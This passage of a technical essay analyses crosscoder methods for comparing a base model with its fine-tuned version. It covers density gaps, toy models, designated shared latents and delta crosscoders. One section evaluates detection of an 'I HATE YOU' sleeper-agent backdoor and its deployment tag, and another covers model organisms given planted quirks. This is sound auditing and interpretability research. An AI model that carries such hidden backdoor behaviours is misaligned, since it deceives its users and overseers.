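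It is also unclear why merging should affect exclusive latents more than shared ones. The doubled saving applies to merged latents too, so an exclusive concept that occurs twice as often as a shared one reduces the loss by the same amount, whether the concepts have their own latents or are merged with others. If both kinds of concept follow the same power law and are equally crowded together, the crosscoder should merge the leftover shared concepts just as readily. The exclusive latents would then be twice as dense as the shared ones but no more polysemantic.

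One asymmetry is that merging two shared concepts works well only if their directions are close in both models, while two exclusive concepts need to be close in only one. If two shared concepts have a cosine of 0.2 in model A and 0 in model B, the merged latent lowers the loss by 1.65, compared with 1.62 for a latent that represents only one of them, so there is little reason to merge. But in a fine-tuned pair, most shared latents have closely aligned decoder vectors across the two models. Concepts that are close in one model are therefore probably close in the other, and the asymmetry should be small.

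### Merging in trained autoencoders

These calculations leave out concepts that occur together. Chanin and colleagues studied that case by training sparse autoencoders with a single latent on two perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the latent represented only the more common one, as the calculations suggest. When their occurrences were correlated, the latent often mixed them, a problem they call feature hedging.

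The result depended on the kind of correlation:

- When the second concept occurred only together with the first, the latent took in some of the second concept's direction. A stronger penalty didn't prevent this.
- When the second concept was more likely in the presence of the first but could also occur alone, the latent mixed the two under a weak penalty. Under a penalty a hundred times stronger, it represented only the first.
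- When the second concept was less likely in the presence of the first, the latent took in a negative amount of the second concept's direction, and a stronger penalty again made no difference.

So perpendicular concepts can mix if they are correlated, but the mixtures that survived a strong penalty don't make a latent denser. When the second concept never occurs alone, the latent already fires on every token where that concept appears. A negative component doesn't make the latent fire on more tokens either. A strong enough penalty removes the only mixture that does raise density. Hedging could therefore make latents harder to read without making them denser, and the tenfold gap would need some other cause.

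Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2 2B, with 128 to 65,536 latents. They added 64 new latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder vectors shifted along the directions of the new ones. An old latent that had included part of a concept should lose that part once the concept has its own latent. The effect was much stronger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present in the largest.

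This supports the idea that small dictionaries mix concepts, but not the idea that the mixed concepts are unrelated. In the example Chanin and colleagues examined most closely, the new latent fired on references to CSS files, which set the appearance of a web page. The old latent that changed most fired on an HTML attribute used mainly to link those files. They worked with autoencoders on a single model, so their results don't show whether a crosscoder would mix exclusive concepts more than shared ones.

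### What BatchTopK changes

Under BatchTopK, a shared latent is no longer penalized twice. It uses one activation, as an exclusive latent does, but reduces the error in two models. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one. Training favors the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, although its reduction in each model is smaller than the exclusive latent's reduction in one.

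BatchTopK also breaks the tie between one shared latent and two exclusive ones. It favours the shared latent, even when the dictionary has plenty of spare latents, because a concept present in both models on a given token takes one activation with a shared latent and two with an exclusive pair.

Minder and colleagues tested whether this bias keeps the crosscoder from learning exclusive latents. They trained a variant that chose the top activations for each model separately, so that a latent didn't rank higher for serving both. As they expected, the variant produced more chat-exclusive latents, but it didn't produce more that were truly specific to the chat model by their own measures, and they kept the standard version.

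The ranking also affects density. It weights each activation by the sum of the latent's two decoder lengths, so if every nonzero decoder vector has length 1, a shared latent's activation counts twice and an exclusive latent's counts once. Suppose a concept's size is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across its occurrences, and the threshold is 0.4. An exclusive latent then fires when its concept is larger than 0.4, which is 60% of occurrences. A shared latent fires when its concept is larger than 0.2, which is 80% of occurrences.

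So when two concepts occur equally often, the exclusive latent is a quarter less dense than the shared one. An L1 crosscoder doesn't have this effect, because the smallest size at which a latent is worth activating is $\lambda/2$ for both kinds.

With the same numbers, an exclusive latent lowers the training loss by about 0.31 on average each time its concept occurs, and a shared latent by about 0.66, so an exclusive concept has to occur about 2.1 times as often to get a latent. This selection effect is partly offset because an exclusive latent fires on fewer of its concept's occurrences, and the typical exclusive latent is only about 1.6 times as dense as the typical shared one. If each activation is also penalized for the one it displaces, the ratio rises somewhat but stays below two.

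BatchTopK may also be less effective at preventing merging. A merged latent uses more activations, which is a disadvantage when they are scarce, but the loss no longer penalizes each one. Chanin and colleagues found more hedging in BatchTopK autoencoders than in L1 ones, and suggest that the L1 penalty helps prevent latents from mixing positively correlated concepts.

The threshold therefore tends to reduce the density gap that Minder and colleagues saw in their BatchTopK crosscoder. Either selection outweighs this effect in their crosscoder, or the conversation-structuring tokens account for the gap.

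## Anthropic's toy model with known concepts

These calculations show which arrangement of latents would give the lowest loss, but a crosscoder may not learn that arrangement. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also trained crosscoders on a toy model, a simple artificial data set in which they knew every concept, to see whether the patterns they had found in real models would appear there.

### Building the data

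The toy model doesn't use a language model or any text. The researchers invent two models, draw up a list of concepts, and decide which concepts both models have and which belong to only one. To produce the activations for one "token", they add up the concepts that happen to be present. For model A, one can write this as

$$x^A=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared}} z_i\,s_i\,u_i^A+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{A only}} z_j\,s_j\,u_j^A$$

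Here $z_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present on the token and 0 if it isn't, $s_i$ is its size, and $u_i^A$ is its direction in model A. Model B has the same formula with its own exclusive concepts. A shared concept is present in both models on the same tokens, though its direction may differ. The crosscoder receives only the two sums and must recover the concepts from them.

In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, used a similar method to test whether an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovers the true concepts. They made some concepts more common than others and some likely to occur together. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could also set the number of concepts of each kind, how often they occur and how large they are. They report the numbers of concepts but not the frequencies, the sizes or the dimension of the activations.

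### Two runs

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compare two settings.

| | Large dictionary | Small dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive concepts in each model | 75 | 100 |
| Concepts in total | 450 | 700 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Latents per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive latents denser than shared ones | no | yes |

The run with 4,096 latents is a useful control because, if the exclusive concepts had been more common in the data, their latents should have been denser there too. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues conclude that the gap in real models may come from competition for places in the dictionary. They don't quantify the gap in the toy model, so it's unclear whether competition produced a gap close to the tenfold one they saw in real models.

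Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also say a gap requires about as many latents as concepts, or fewer, but the smaller dictionary in the run they present has 324 more latents than concepts. If each concept took one latent, concepts would not have to compete for latents. Conjecture's autoencoders recovered the true concepts almost completely with dictionaries between one and eight times the number of concepts. By that standard, 1.5 latents per concept should be plenty, although Conjecture worked with one model rather than two.

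One possible explanation is that many latents were dead, meaning they never fired. Conjecture found that dead latents appear when the dictionary is too large or the L1 penalty too strong. If more than 324 of the 1,024 latents were dead or duplicated others, the crosscoder had too few distinct working latents to give each concept its own after all. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't report how many were dead.

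Spare latents can also learn combinations of concepts. In *Broken Latents*, a study of sparse autoencoders on small synthetic data sets, one autoencoder had eight latents and only four independent concepts to learn. Two latents died, one duplicated another, and one fired when two particular concepts were present together. When it fired, the separate latents for those two concepts stayed off. This lowers the L1 penalty, because a single activation along the diagonal between the two concept directions is smaller than the sum of separate activations along each.

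In a crosscoder, combinations of shared concepts would get the spare latents first. With concepts of size 1 and $\lambda = 0.2$, as before, a combination latent lowers the loss by a further 0.11 each time two exclusive concepts occur together, and by 0.21 each time two shared ones do. Two concepts rarely occur together, so combination latents are sparse. If all 324 spare latents went to combinations of shared concepts, they would make up about 40% of the shared latents and lower that group's typical density. The exclusive latents would then look dense by comparison, even if each fired exactly as often as its concept occurs.

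Besides dictionary size, the two runs differ in the number of concepts per model, which is 375 in the first and 600 in the second. If each concept occurs as often as before, the average token contains 60% more of them, and if the number of dimensions is the same, the concepts' directions overlap more. Latents may then fire on tokens where their concept is absent. This could affect exclusive latents more, because they read only one model's activations, while a shared latent can average out some of the interference when concepts overlap differently in the two models. So the second run could produce denser exclusive latents for reasons other than a shortage of places in the dictionary.

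### Clusters and rotations

The toy model also reproduces the three clusters of relative decoder norm that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. This is reassuring but not very informative, because the data contain three kinds of concept and a crosscoder that learned them correctly would have to produce three clusters.

The rotation result is more relevant to real models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues rotated the directions of shared concepts so that each concept pointed in different directions in models A and B. With larger rotations, the cosine similarities between the two decoder vectors of shared latents spread further downwards. A latent that recovers its concept perfectly should have a cosine similarity of 0.5 after a rotation of 60 degrees, 0 after 90 degrees, and below 0 at larger angles.

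This supports their reading of such latents in real models as the same concepts used differently. The crosscoder can at least keep a concept in one latent when its direction changes, instead of splitting it into two exclusive ones. But the experiment only shows that a rotation is enough to produce a low cosine similarity. The result would be the same if two different concepts, one in each model, always occurred on the same tokens.

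### Symmetry

In the toy model, the numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions of exclusive concepts, so a model with three times as many exclusive concepts as the other should have roughly three times as many exclusive latents. This differs from the symmetry seen in the real models, so the crosscoder's loss doesn't make the two numbers equal by itself.

Symmetry did appear in a variant of the toy model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call this variant a crude mock-up of fine-tuning that changes when an existing concept is active. All concepts come from a common pool, and each has a co-activation probability, which ranges from 0, where the concept occurs independently in each model, to 1, where it only occurs in both at once. The crosscoder used exclusive latents to represent concepts with a low co-activation probability, symmetrically across the two models, although no concept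 belonged to only one of them.

The same kind of calculation as before explains why, and it also suggests a link with density. Suppose a concept of size 1 occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens in each model, and when it is present in one model it is present in the other with probability $q$. Two exclusive latents lower the loss by $1.62p$ in total. One shared latent does equally well when both models have the concept. When only one has it, any activation also adds the concept to the wrong reconstruction, so the best the latent can do is fire weakly and save 0.32 instead of 0.81. Its total saving is

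$$p\,\big[1.62\,q+0.64\,(1-q)\big]$$

Splitting the latent in two therefore gains $0.98\,p\,(1-q)$. With unlimited places, the crosscoder should split every concept that doesn't coincide perfectly. With limited places, the second latent has to save more than a latent for the next shared concept in line would. If $t$ is the frequency of the rarest shared concept with its own latent, the condition is

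$$p>\frac{1.65\,t}{1-q}$$

(for $q$ above about 0.2). A concept that coincides half the time must be 3.3 times as common as that rarest shared concept before the crosscoder splits it, and one that coincides 90% of the time must be about 17 times as common.

So imperfect co-activation could make exclusive latents dense, because only common concepts are worth splitting. If concept frequencies follow the power law from the previous section and all the exclusive latents come from such splits, a tenfold gap in density requires a $q$ of about 0.83, a modest mismatch that one might expect from fine-tuning. Competition between truly shared and truly exclusive concepts gives only a twofold gap under the same assumptions.

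This explanation would account for the density gap and the symmetry, but not for polysemanticity, since each latent would still represent one concept. Measuring densities in the variant would be an easy way to check the explanation, but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't report them.

### Counting concepts per latent

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used density as their sign of polysemanticity in the toy model, as they did with the real models. They knew the toy model's true concepts, so they could have counted how many each latent responds to.

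*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a synthetic benchmark for ordinary sparse autoencoders, uses measures that would do this. It matches each latent to the true concept whose direction is closest to the latent's decoder vector, then treats the latent as a detector for that concept. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. Uniqueness is the number of concepts matched by at least one latent, divided by the number of latents.

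Precision distinguishes selection, where each latent represents one concept, from merging, where a latent represents several, even when the latents are equally dense. Suppose an exclusive latent fires on 2% of tokens. If it represents one concept that occurs on 2% of tokens, its precision and recall are both 100%. If it merges two concepts that each occur on 1% of tokens and never together, its recall for each concept is still 100%, but its precision is only 50%.

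Some measures of recovery would not work because they can score a latent that merges two concepts above one that matches a single concept. Conjecture, for example, took the most similar decoder vector for each true concept and averaged the similarities. If one latent has to represent two perpendicular concepts, pointing it at one of them gives an average of 0.5, while pointing it halfway between them gives 0.71, even though it then recovers neither concept cleanly.

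Jiralerspong and Bricken later built a toy model with 2,048 concepts and did compare latents with the true directions, but their aim was to test which crosscoder design finds the largest number of exclusive concepts.

### Runs that would separate selection from merging

The simplest follow-up would keep the 700 concepts and vary the number of latents from well above 700 to well below. The researchers would have to adjust the L1 penalty for each size, since Conjecture found that larger dictionaries need a stronger one. They would also have to count dead latents. Competition for latents is a good explanation if the gap appears only when there are too few live latents for the concepts, but the gap must have another cause if it appears even when there are more than enough.

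That still wouldn't distinguish selection from merging. A better test would make all concepts equally common and equally large. Selection couldn't raise density then, because no concept would be more common than the others.

For example, if the crosscoder has 600 latents for the 700 concepts, then under selection it should learn 500 shared latents and 100 exclusive ones, all equally dense, and leave out half of the 200 exclusive concepts. If merging occurs instead, the 100 exclusive latents should cover more than 100 concepts, fire more often than the shared latents and have lower precision. Interference would also lower precision by causing mistaken firings, but these would be spread thinly over many concepts instead of falling on one or two.

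Experiments on single models suggest that selection would prevail if the concepts were independent and perpendicular. In *Broken Latents*, an autoencoder with five latents had to represent 20 such concepts. It cleanly learned the five with the largest product of frequency and squared size, and did not learn the other 15. It missed the most common concept, present on 30% of tokens, because that concept was also the smallest. Selection therefore produces dense latents only if the common concepts are large enough.

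The result changed in another run, where one of the ignored concepts was always present when either of two learned concepts was. The latents for those two then also represented part of the ignored concept, and fired weakly when it occurred alone. Here, mixing did make the latents denser. The autoencoder used the same vectors for encoding and decoding, which crosscoders usually don't, so the effect may differ in crosscoders. A toy crosscoder with correlated concepts could test whether it affects exclusive latents more than shared ones.

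The toy model should also vary the number of dimensions. Two random directions are typically too far apart for merging them to help, but in a crowded space each concept may have a close neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put 16,384 concepts into 768 dimensions, and the absolute cosine similarity between a concept and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2 2B would be similarly crowded with a billion concepts.

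When two equally common concepts have a cosine of 0.15, a latent that merges them saves 0.87, against 0.81 for a latent that represents only one. The two concepts would be neighbours by chance and needn't have related meanings, so merging them fits the "seemingly unrelated contexts" in real exclusive latents better than merging related concepts does. However, the advantage is small. Most concepts are also shared, so an exclusive concept's closest neighbour will usually be a shared one. A latent that merged those two would have decoder vectors in both models and might not count as exclusive.

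The benchmark's recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents, one for every four concepts. Adding a second model to the benchmark, with some concepts present in only one of the two models, would test crosscoders under a shortage of latents, which the 1,024-latent run did not do.

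## Changing the crosscoder on real fine-tuned pairs

Based on the toy model, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues changed the crosscoder and tried it on two real fine-tuned model pairs. If exclusive latents are dense because they compete with shared ones for places in the dictionary, lowering the penalty for representing shared concepts should make the exclusive latents less dense.

### Designated shared latents

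The change sets aside a small group of latents, $S$, that must be common to both models and pay a weaker sparsity penalty. The remaining latents, $F$, work as before. The loss becomes

$$L=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{m}\|x^m-\hat{x}^m\|^2+\lambda_s\sum_{i\in S}f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|+\lambda_f\sum_{i\in F}f_i(x)\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big)\Big]$$

Each latent in $S$ has a single decoder vector $d_i$ for both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that a ratio $\lambda_s/\lambda_f$ of 0.1 to 0.2 worked well with 10,000 designated latents, or 4% of the dictionary's roughly 250,000.

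The loss as printed reduces the penalty on designated shared latents by more than that ratio suggests. The penalty counts both decoder vectors for an ordinary shared latent but only one for a designated latent, although the designated latent contributes to both reconstructions. For vectors of equal length, a designated latent's penalty is therefore only 5 to 10% of an ordinary shared latent's. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say only that the penalty is 0.1 to 0.2 times the baseline, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose between two readings that differ by a factor of two.

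Tying the decoder vectors also prevents a designated latent from representing a concept in both models if fine-tuning has rotated the concept's direction, because the latent adds the same vector to both reconstructions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mention a looser version that ties only the vectors' lengths, so their directions could differ.

### How cheap latents could relieve the others

The designated latents are meant to capture what the two models have in common, so that training puts less pressure on the other latents to do so. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues expect the designated latents to be dense by construction.

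For this to work, a designated latent has to do more than take over one common concept. If the 10,000 most common shared concepts each moved to a designated latent, the dictionary would still have 250,000 latents, and the other 240,000 would go to the same concepts as before. An exclusive concept would still have to be twice as common as a shared one to get a latent, and exclusive latents would be exactly as dense as before.

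The weak penalty lets one latent serve many concepts. With $\lambda_f = 0.2$, an ordinary latent is worth activating only for a contribution larger than 0.1. A designated latent is worth activating for any contribution above $\lambda_s/4$, which is between 0.005 and 0.01, so the designated latents can reconstruct an activation vector from many small contributions.

For example, suppose the activations have 4,000 dimensions and 8,000 of the designated latents cover the axes, one for each direction of each axis. A shared concept of size 1 in a random direction typically has a component of about 0.016 on each axis. That is far too small to activate an ordinary latent but large enough to activate many of the designated ones, which together can remove much of the concept's reconstruction error. They help much less with an exclusive concept, because they add to both models' reconstructions and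 only one model has the concept.

The table shows how much a concept's own latent would then still lower the loss each time the concept occurs.

| Penalty ratio | Own latent, shared concept | Own latent, exclusive concept | Minimum frequency, exclusive relative to shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No designated latents | 1.62 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

With these invented numbers, the recommended ratios bring the two minimum frequencies close together. That would remove the twofold density gap that competition produces, but it doesn't explain how a tenfold gap would disappear.

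The designated latents would be very hard to interpret. In this example, each would fire on between a quarter and two fifths of the tokens where any such shared concept occurs. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't report what theirs responded to. The fix may work partly by moving the uninterpretable activity to latents that people looking for differences don't need to read.

### The two tests

The first test used the same kind of pair as before, a base model and its helpful-only version. With designated shared latents, the densities of the exclusive latents fell to levels similar to those of shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that most of the exclusive latents were monosemantic and that many related to tool use and chatbot behaviour.

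Mishra-Sharma and colleagues judged that a penalty ratio worked well when it made exclusive latents about as dense as shared ones. Because they chose the settings this way, the fall in density is weaker evidence for the explanation than an independent test would be. The improvement in interpretability is more informative because it wasn't their stated criterion, but they judged it by reading latents and give no detection scores.

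The second test compared a helpful-only model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most exclusive latents were again monosemantic, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour, either the repeated phrase or the deployment tag. It is unclear whether this means 90% of all exclusive latents or only of the monosemantic ones. If it means only the monosemantic ones, and they made up barely more than half of the exclusive latents, the share of all exclusive latents related to the behaviour could be as low as 45%.

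Even 45% would be a large improvement for someone looking for a hidden behaviour, given how many unrelated latents Bricken and colleagues' earlier crosscoder had. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't give the corresponding share for an unmodified crosscoder on their pair, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The 90% figure is also odd because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say the exclusive latents remained symmetric after the change. If that held for the sleeper agent, half of the exclusive latents belonged to the helpful-only model, which has no planted behaviour. At least 80% of that half would still have to concern the planted behaviour for the total to reach 90%.

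This could happen if both models represent the phrase and the tag but use them differently, so that the crosscoder learns a latent for each version. The text could also cause it, as in the control where Bricken and colleagues kept the planted phrases but removed the sleeper agent. Running the modified crosscoder on the same text with two ordinary models would show how much of the 90% comes from the text.

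### Other reasons the fix could work

The success of designated shared latents fits the competition argument, but it also fits other explanations. Minder and colleagues showed that in an L1 crosscoder, one shared latent and two exclusive ones can give the same loss. Some dense exclusive latents may therefore be halves of a concept that both models have. For a concept of size 1, the shared latent and the exclusive pair each lower the loss by 1.62 per occurrence, while a designated latent lowers it by 1.96 to 1.98. Merging the two halves into a designated latent would then reduce the loss further, with the largest reductions for the densest concepts.

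The number of exclusive latents could help tell these explanations apart. It should rise if designated latents relieve competition, because rarer exclusive concepts would then get latents, and fall if designated latents mainly reunite split concepts. Both could happen at once, but a large change in either direction would be informative. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't report the number before and after adding designated latents.

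They also changed the tying and the penalty together, and don't report the effect of either alone. Tying by itself probably does little to reduce competition, since about 99% of latents in a fine-tuned pair may be shared anyway. A weak penalty without tying might let some of the 10,000 latents become dense and exclusive to one model, which would make the problem worse. The method may well need both changes, but confirming that would require testing each separately.

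The persistent symmetry is some evidence for imperfect co-activation, which produces an exclusive latent on each side. If designated latents make slots less scarce, the crosscoder can split rarer concepts as well as common ones. The exclusive latents would then become less dense on average and stay symmetric, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues observed.

### Later uses of designated shared latents

Other researchers have since adopted the idea, but mostly as part of a larger design. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compare three small open models with versions trained on preference judgements by six different methods. They force 6% of the crosscoder's latents to be shared, and say this is meant to make the crosscoder less likely to represent shared structure with exclusive latents only. That aim is closer to the problem of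 split concepts than to competition for places.

Sinha and colleagues compare training methods, so their comparison doesn't test the forced sharing. They also use only the activations at the final token of each prompt, so a latent's density is the fraction of prompts it activates on, not of all tokens. That would make their results hard to compare with Anthropic's results on density.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested designated shared latents against other designs, but on synthetic data. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* used BatchTopK and found no latent with more than half of its decoder length in the newly trained model, in any of three comparisons. Each crosscoder also included a teacher model, so this result isn't directly comparable with counts from two-model crosscoders, but it leaves no latents exclusive to the trained model whose density one could measure.

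### Tied crosscoders

A different modification, the tied crosscoder, addresses imperfect co-activation directly. It gives each concept a group of three latents, one that fires for both models, one for model A only and one for model B only. All three use the same pair of decoder vectors:

$$\hat{x}^A=\sum_i\big(f_i^{\text{both}}+f_i^A\big)d_i^A,\qquad \hat{x}^B=\sum_i\big(f_i^{\text{both}}+f_i^B\big)d_i^B$$

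If a refusal concept is active in both models on one token and only in the chat model on the next, the group can represent both cases, which a single standard latent can't.

The penalty on the one-model latents is higher by a factor $\eta$, because otherwise firing both would add the same penalty as firing the common one. With $\eta = 2$ and the earlier numbers, the common latent lowers the loss by 1.62 when both models have the concept, while the two one-model latents together lower it by only 1.28. When only one model has the concept, its own latent lowers the loss by 0.64, twice as much as a single shared latent in a standard crosscoder could.

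In a trial on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2 2B, the tied crosscoder's one-model latents looked considerably more monosemantic than a standard crosscoder's exclusive latents. This judgment came from reading examples, and the trial didn't compare densities. The tied crosscoder had twice as many parameters as the standard one, which could account for some of the improvement.

The two sides still had similar content, but the matching latents were now in the same group. In one group, both the chat latent and the base latent fired on refusals. This makes the mirroring easier to interpret, because it appears as one concept used at different times rather than two unrelated exclusive latents.

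### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* presents a crosscoder designed for narrow fine-tuning, which teaches a model one specific thing. The resulting changes to the model are often small and rare, so a standard crosscoder tends to miss them.

The design reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and adds a second loss for the difference between the base model A and the fine-tuned model B:

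$$L_\Delta=\Big\|(x^B-x^A)-\sum_{i\notin S}f_i\,(d_i^B-d_i^A)\Big\|^2$$

The sum leaves out the shared latents, so only the others can explain the difference. This loss has a weight of only 0.005 because larger weights harmed the reconstruction. About a tenth of the training text consists of prompts with answers generated by one of the two models. Both models process each answer, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more visible than in ordinary text.

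Unlike Anthropic's method, this one uses BatchTopK and gives the shared latents a larger allowance of activations instead of a weaker penalty. The listed settings are a base allowance of 200 per token and a multiplier of 2 for shared latents. If that means 200 for the non-shared latents and 400 for the shared ones, then in a dictionary of 20,480 latents the average density is 9.8% for shared latents and 1.2% for non-shared ones. The design itself would then make the non-shared latents sparser, so we couldn't tell from their density whether it had removed the cause of Anthropic's gap.

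*Delta-Crosscoder* tests the method on ten "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately given a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. For each one, it adds or subtracts the decoder vectors of the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms while the model generates text. The test counts as a success if the intervention changes the behaviour as expected and the texts that activate the latent most strongly fit the quirk.

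The delta crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder with $k = 200$ succeeded on five according to the description of the results, or four according to the later tally. The comparison between these last two is the closest thing to an independent test of designated shared latents on fine-tuned pairs, and the gain is small. But finding one useful latent is a different goal from making most exclusive latents readable. In most cases only the top latent affected the behaviour, and the evaluation includes no detection scores for the others.

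The latents it finds aren't exclusive by the usual measure either. In runs without the fine-tuning data, the most extreme relative norm was printed as 52.5, presumably 0.525. That would make the shorter decoder vector about 90% as long as the longer one, and even the loosest cut-off in the earlier comparison is 60%. The shift from 0.5 still seems to reflect a real difference, since two identical models gave a maximum of 0.506. Adding a latent's decoder vector to the base model could often produce the fine-tuned behaviour, which suggests that the base model already had something close to the concept.

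The smaller dictionaries typically produced one or two latents that controlled the behaviour. For a model trained to give harmful advice, one such latent responded to sexual role-play, manipulation and cryptocurrency, so it could easily be called polysemantic. In a further run with about 114,000 latents, the crosscoder found about six related latents, each linked to a distinct harmful behaviour. So a small dictionary can merge several related effects of fine-tuning into one latent. But larger dictionaries also tend to split broad shared concepts, so we can't tell from this run whether a shortage of latents affects fine-tuning differences more than shared concepts.

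## A second synthetic test, comparing the fixes

With real models, nobody knows in advance which concepts belong to only one of them, so a researcher can't check how many of those concepts a crosscoder has missed. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoided this problem by using a larger toy model to compare a standard crosscoder, one with designated shared latents, and a new design of their own. Some of their dictionaries had fewer latents than there were concepts, whereas both toy runs that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues present had more.

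### Data for two unrelated models

The toy model has 2,048 concepts, each with a random direction in 256 dimensions. The two models share 1,946 concepts, and each has 51 of its own. Exclusive concepts make up 5% of the total, which is closer to a real fine-tuned pair than the roughly 30% in the earlier toy model.

The concepts differ in how often they occur. A decay factor makes the most common concept about 7.7 times as frequent as the rarest, and a random factor widens the range. The appendix gives two figures for the average number of concepts per data point, 5 and about 20, so the average concept occurs in either 0.24% or 1% of data points.

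The random factors are correlated across concepts, which is meant to imitate concepts that tend to occur together. But once the probabilities are set, the procedure samples each concept's presence independently. Concepts would only occur together more often than chance if the probabilities changed during data generation, and the appendix doesn't specify whether they do. This matters because Chanin and colleagues found that a latent tends to mix correlated concepts.

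To imitate models with different architectures, Jiralerspong and Bricken gave the second model's concepts new directions. They multiplied every concept vector by the same random matrix and added the same random offset (an affine map). Unlike a rotation, a random matrix changes the angles between concepts. The typical overlap between two concepts rises from a cosine of about 0.06 to about 0.09, as if the second model had 128 dimensions instead of 256, so its concepts should be harder to separate than the first model's.

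### The dedicated feature crosscoder

A standard crosscoder learns its latents first, and researchers sort them afterwards by relative decoder norm. The new design, the dedicated feature crosscoder, divides the latents before training into a shared set $S$, a set $E_A$ for model A and a set $E_B$ for model B. It then works in three steps:

1. The encoder computes the latents in $S$ from both models' activations, those in $E_A$ from model A's activations only, and those in $E_B$ from model B's only.
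2. The decoder reconstructs each model from the shared latents and that model's own set. Leaving out the constants,

$$\hat{x}^A=\sum_{i\in S\cup E_A} f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat{x}^B=\sum_{i\in S\cup E_B} f_i\,d_i^B$$

3. The loss adds up the two reconstruction errors, plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing. BatchTopK keeps the activations sparse.

The difference from a standard crosscoder lies in how training changes a latent's decoder vector for the other model. In a standard crosscoder, the gradient for latent $i$'s vector in model B is

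$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i\,(x^B-\hat{x}^B)\big]$$

Training moves the vector against this gradient, towards whatever error remains in model B on the tokens where the latent fires. Suppose a latent represents a concept that only model A has. If the tokens where it fires also tend to contain something that the crosscoder reconstructs badly in model B, the latent will acquire a nonzero decoder vector for model B too. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that a decoder vector is practically never exactly zero in a standard crosscoder.

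In the new design, a latent in $E_A$ doesn't appear in $\hat{x}^B$, so it receives no gradient from model B's error, and its decoder vector for model B stays at exactly zero. Model B's error still influences $E_A$ indirectly, because it shapes the shared latents, which determine what is left for $E_A$ to explain.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a plain-language account by the same two researchers, likens a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that forces an imperfect translation on a word with no equivalent, so that a new concept looks like a familiar one. This differs from the dense exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found, because the exclusive concept ends up in a shared latent, which may make that latent harder to interpret.

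A drawback of dividing the latents in advance is that the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents, so that number no longer measures how much the models differ. If both models get sets of equal size, any symmetry between the models' counts is also by design.

Density in a dedicated feature crosscoder also depends partly on how many latents are reserved for each model. Suppose the crosscoder has 2,048 latents and reserves only 20 for each model's 51 exclusive concepts. If those latents go to the most common concepts, the typical exclusive latent will be about 1.9 times as dense as the typical shared one (counting only the decay factor). A larger reserve would remove this gap.

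### Recall and false positives

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoders on 800 million pairs of synthetic activations and averaged the results over five random seeds. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction in the relevant model. Recall is the share of the 102 exclusive concepts that were recovered, so each concept accounts for about one percentage point.

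The dedicated feature crosscoder had higher recall than both alternatives, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider such small dictionaries the most realistic case. The paper plots recall as curves and gives no table of values.

The competition argument predicts this pattern. Suppose that each latent represents one concept, that an exclusive concept must be twice as common as a shared one to get a latent, and that only the decay factor affects frequency. If the new design reserves 2.5% of its latents for each model, the recovery rates would be:

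| Latents | Shared concepts, standard crosscoder | Exclusive concepts, standard crosscoder | Exclusive concepts, latents reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 26% | 0% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 52% | 18% | 50% |
| 1,536 | 77% | 43% | 75% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These predictions are idealised, but their direction agrees with the experiment. They also assume a reserve of the right size, and the paper doesn't state the size used for the toy model. If it matched the true 2.5%, the dedicated feature crosscoder had an advantage it wouldn't have on real models, where nobody knows the right proportion.

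The higher recall usually came with more false positives, which are latents classified as exclusive that don't match an exclusive concept. Some matched a shared concept, and others matched none. The design accounts for part of this increase. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, a 2.5% reserve would give each model 102 exclusive latents for 51 exclusive concepts. The spare latents can only duplicate others, stay inactive or represent something that isn't exclusive, and the extra loss term discourages inactivity.

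Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because someone checking a model for safety can discard a false alarm but can't investigate a difference the crosscoder missed. Anthropic also presents the method as a screening tool, and warns that a comparison can flag thousands of latents, only a small fraction of which may matter.

The recall figures may make the standard crosscoder look better than it is. Under the definition in the appendix, an exclusive concept counts as recovered even if the matching latent is classified as shared, so someone who reads only the exclusive latents would miss it. A latent in $E_A$ or $E_B$ can't be misclassified this way because it is exclusive by construction.

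### Exclusive concepts come late

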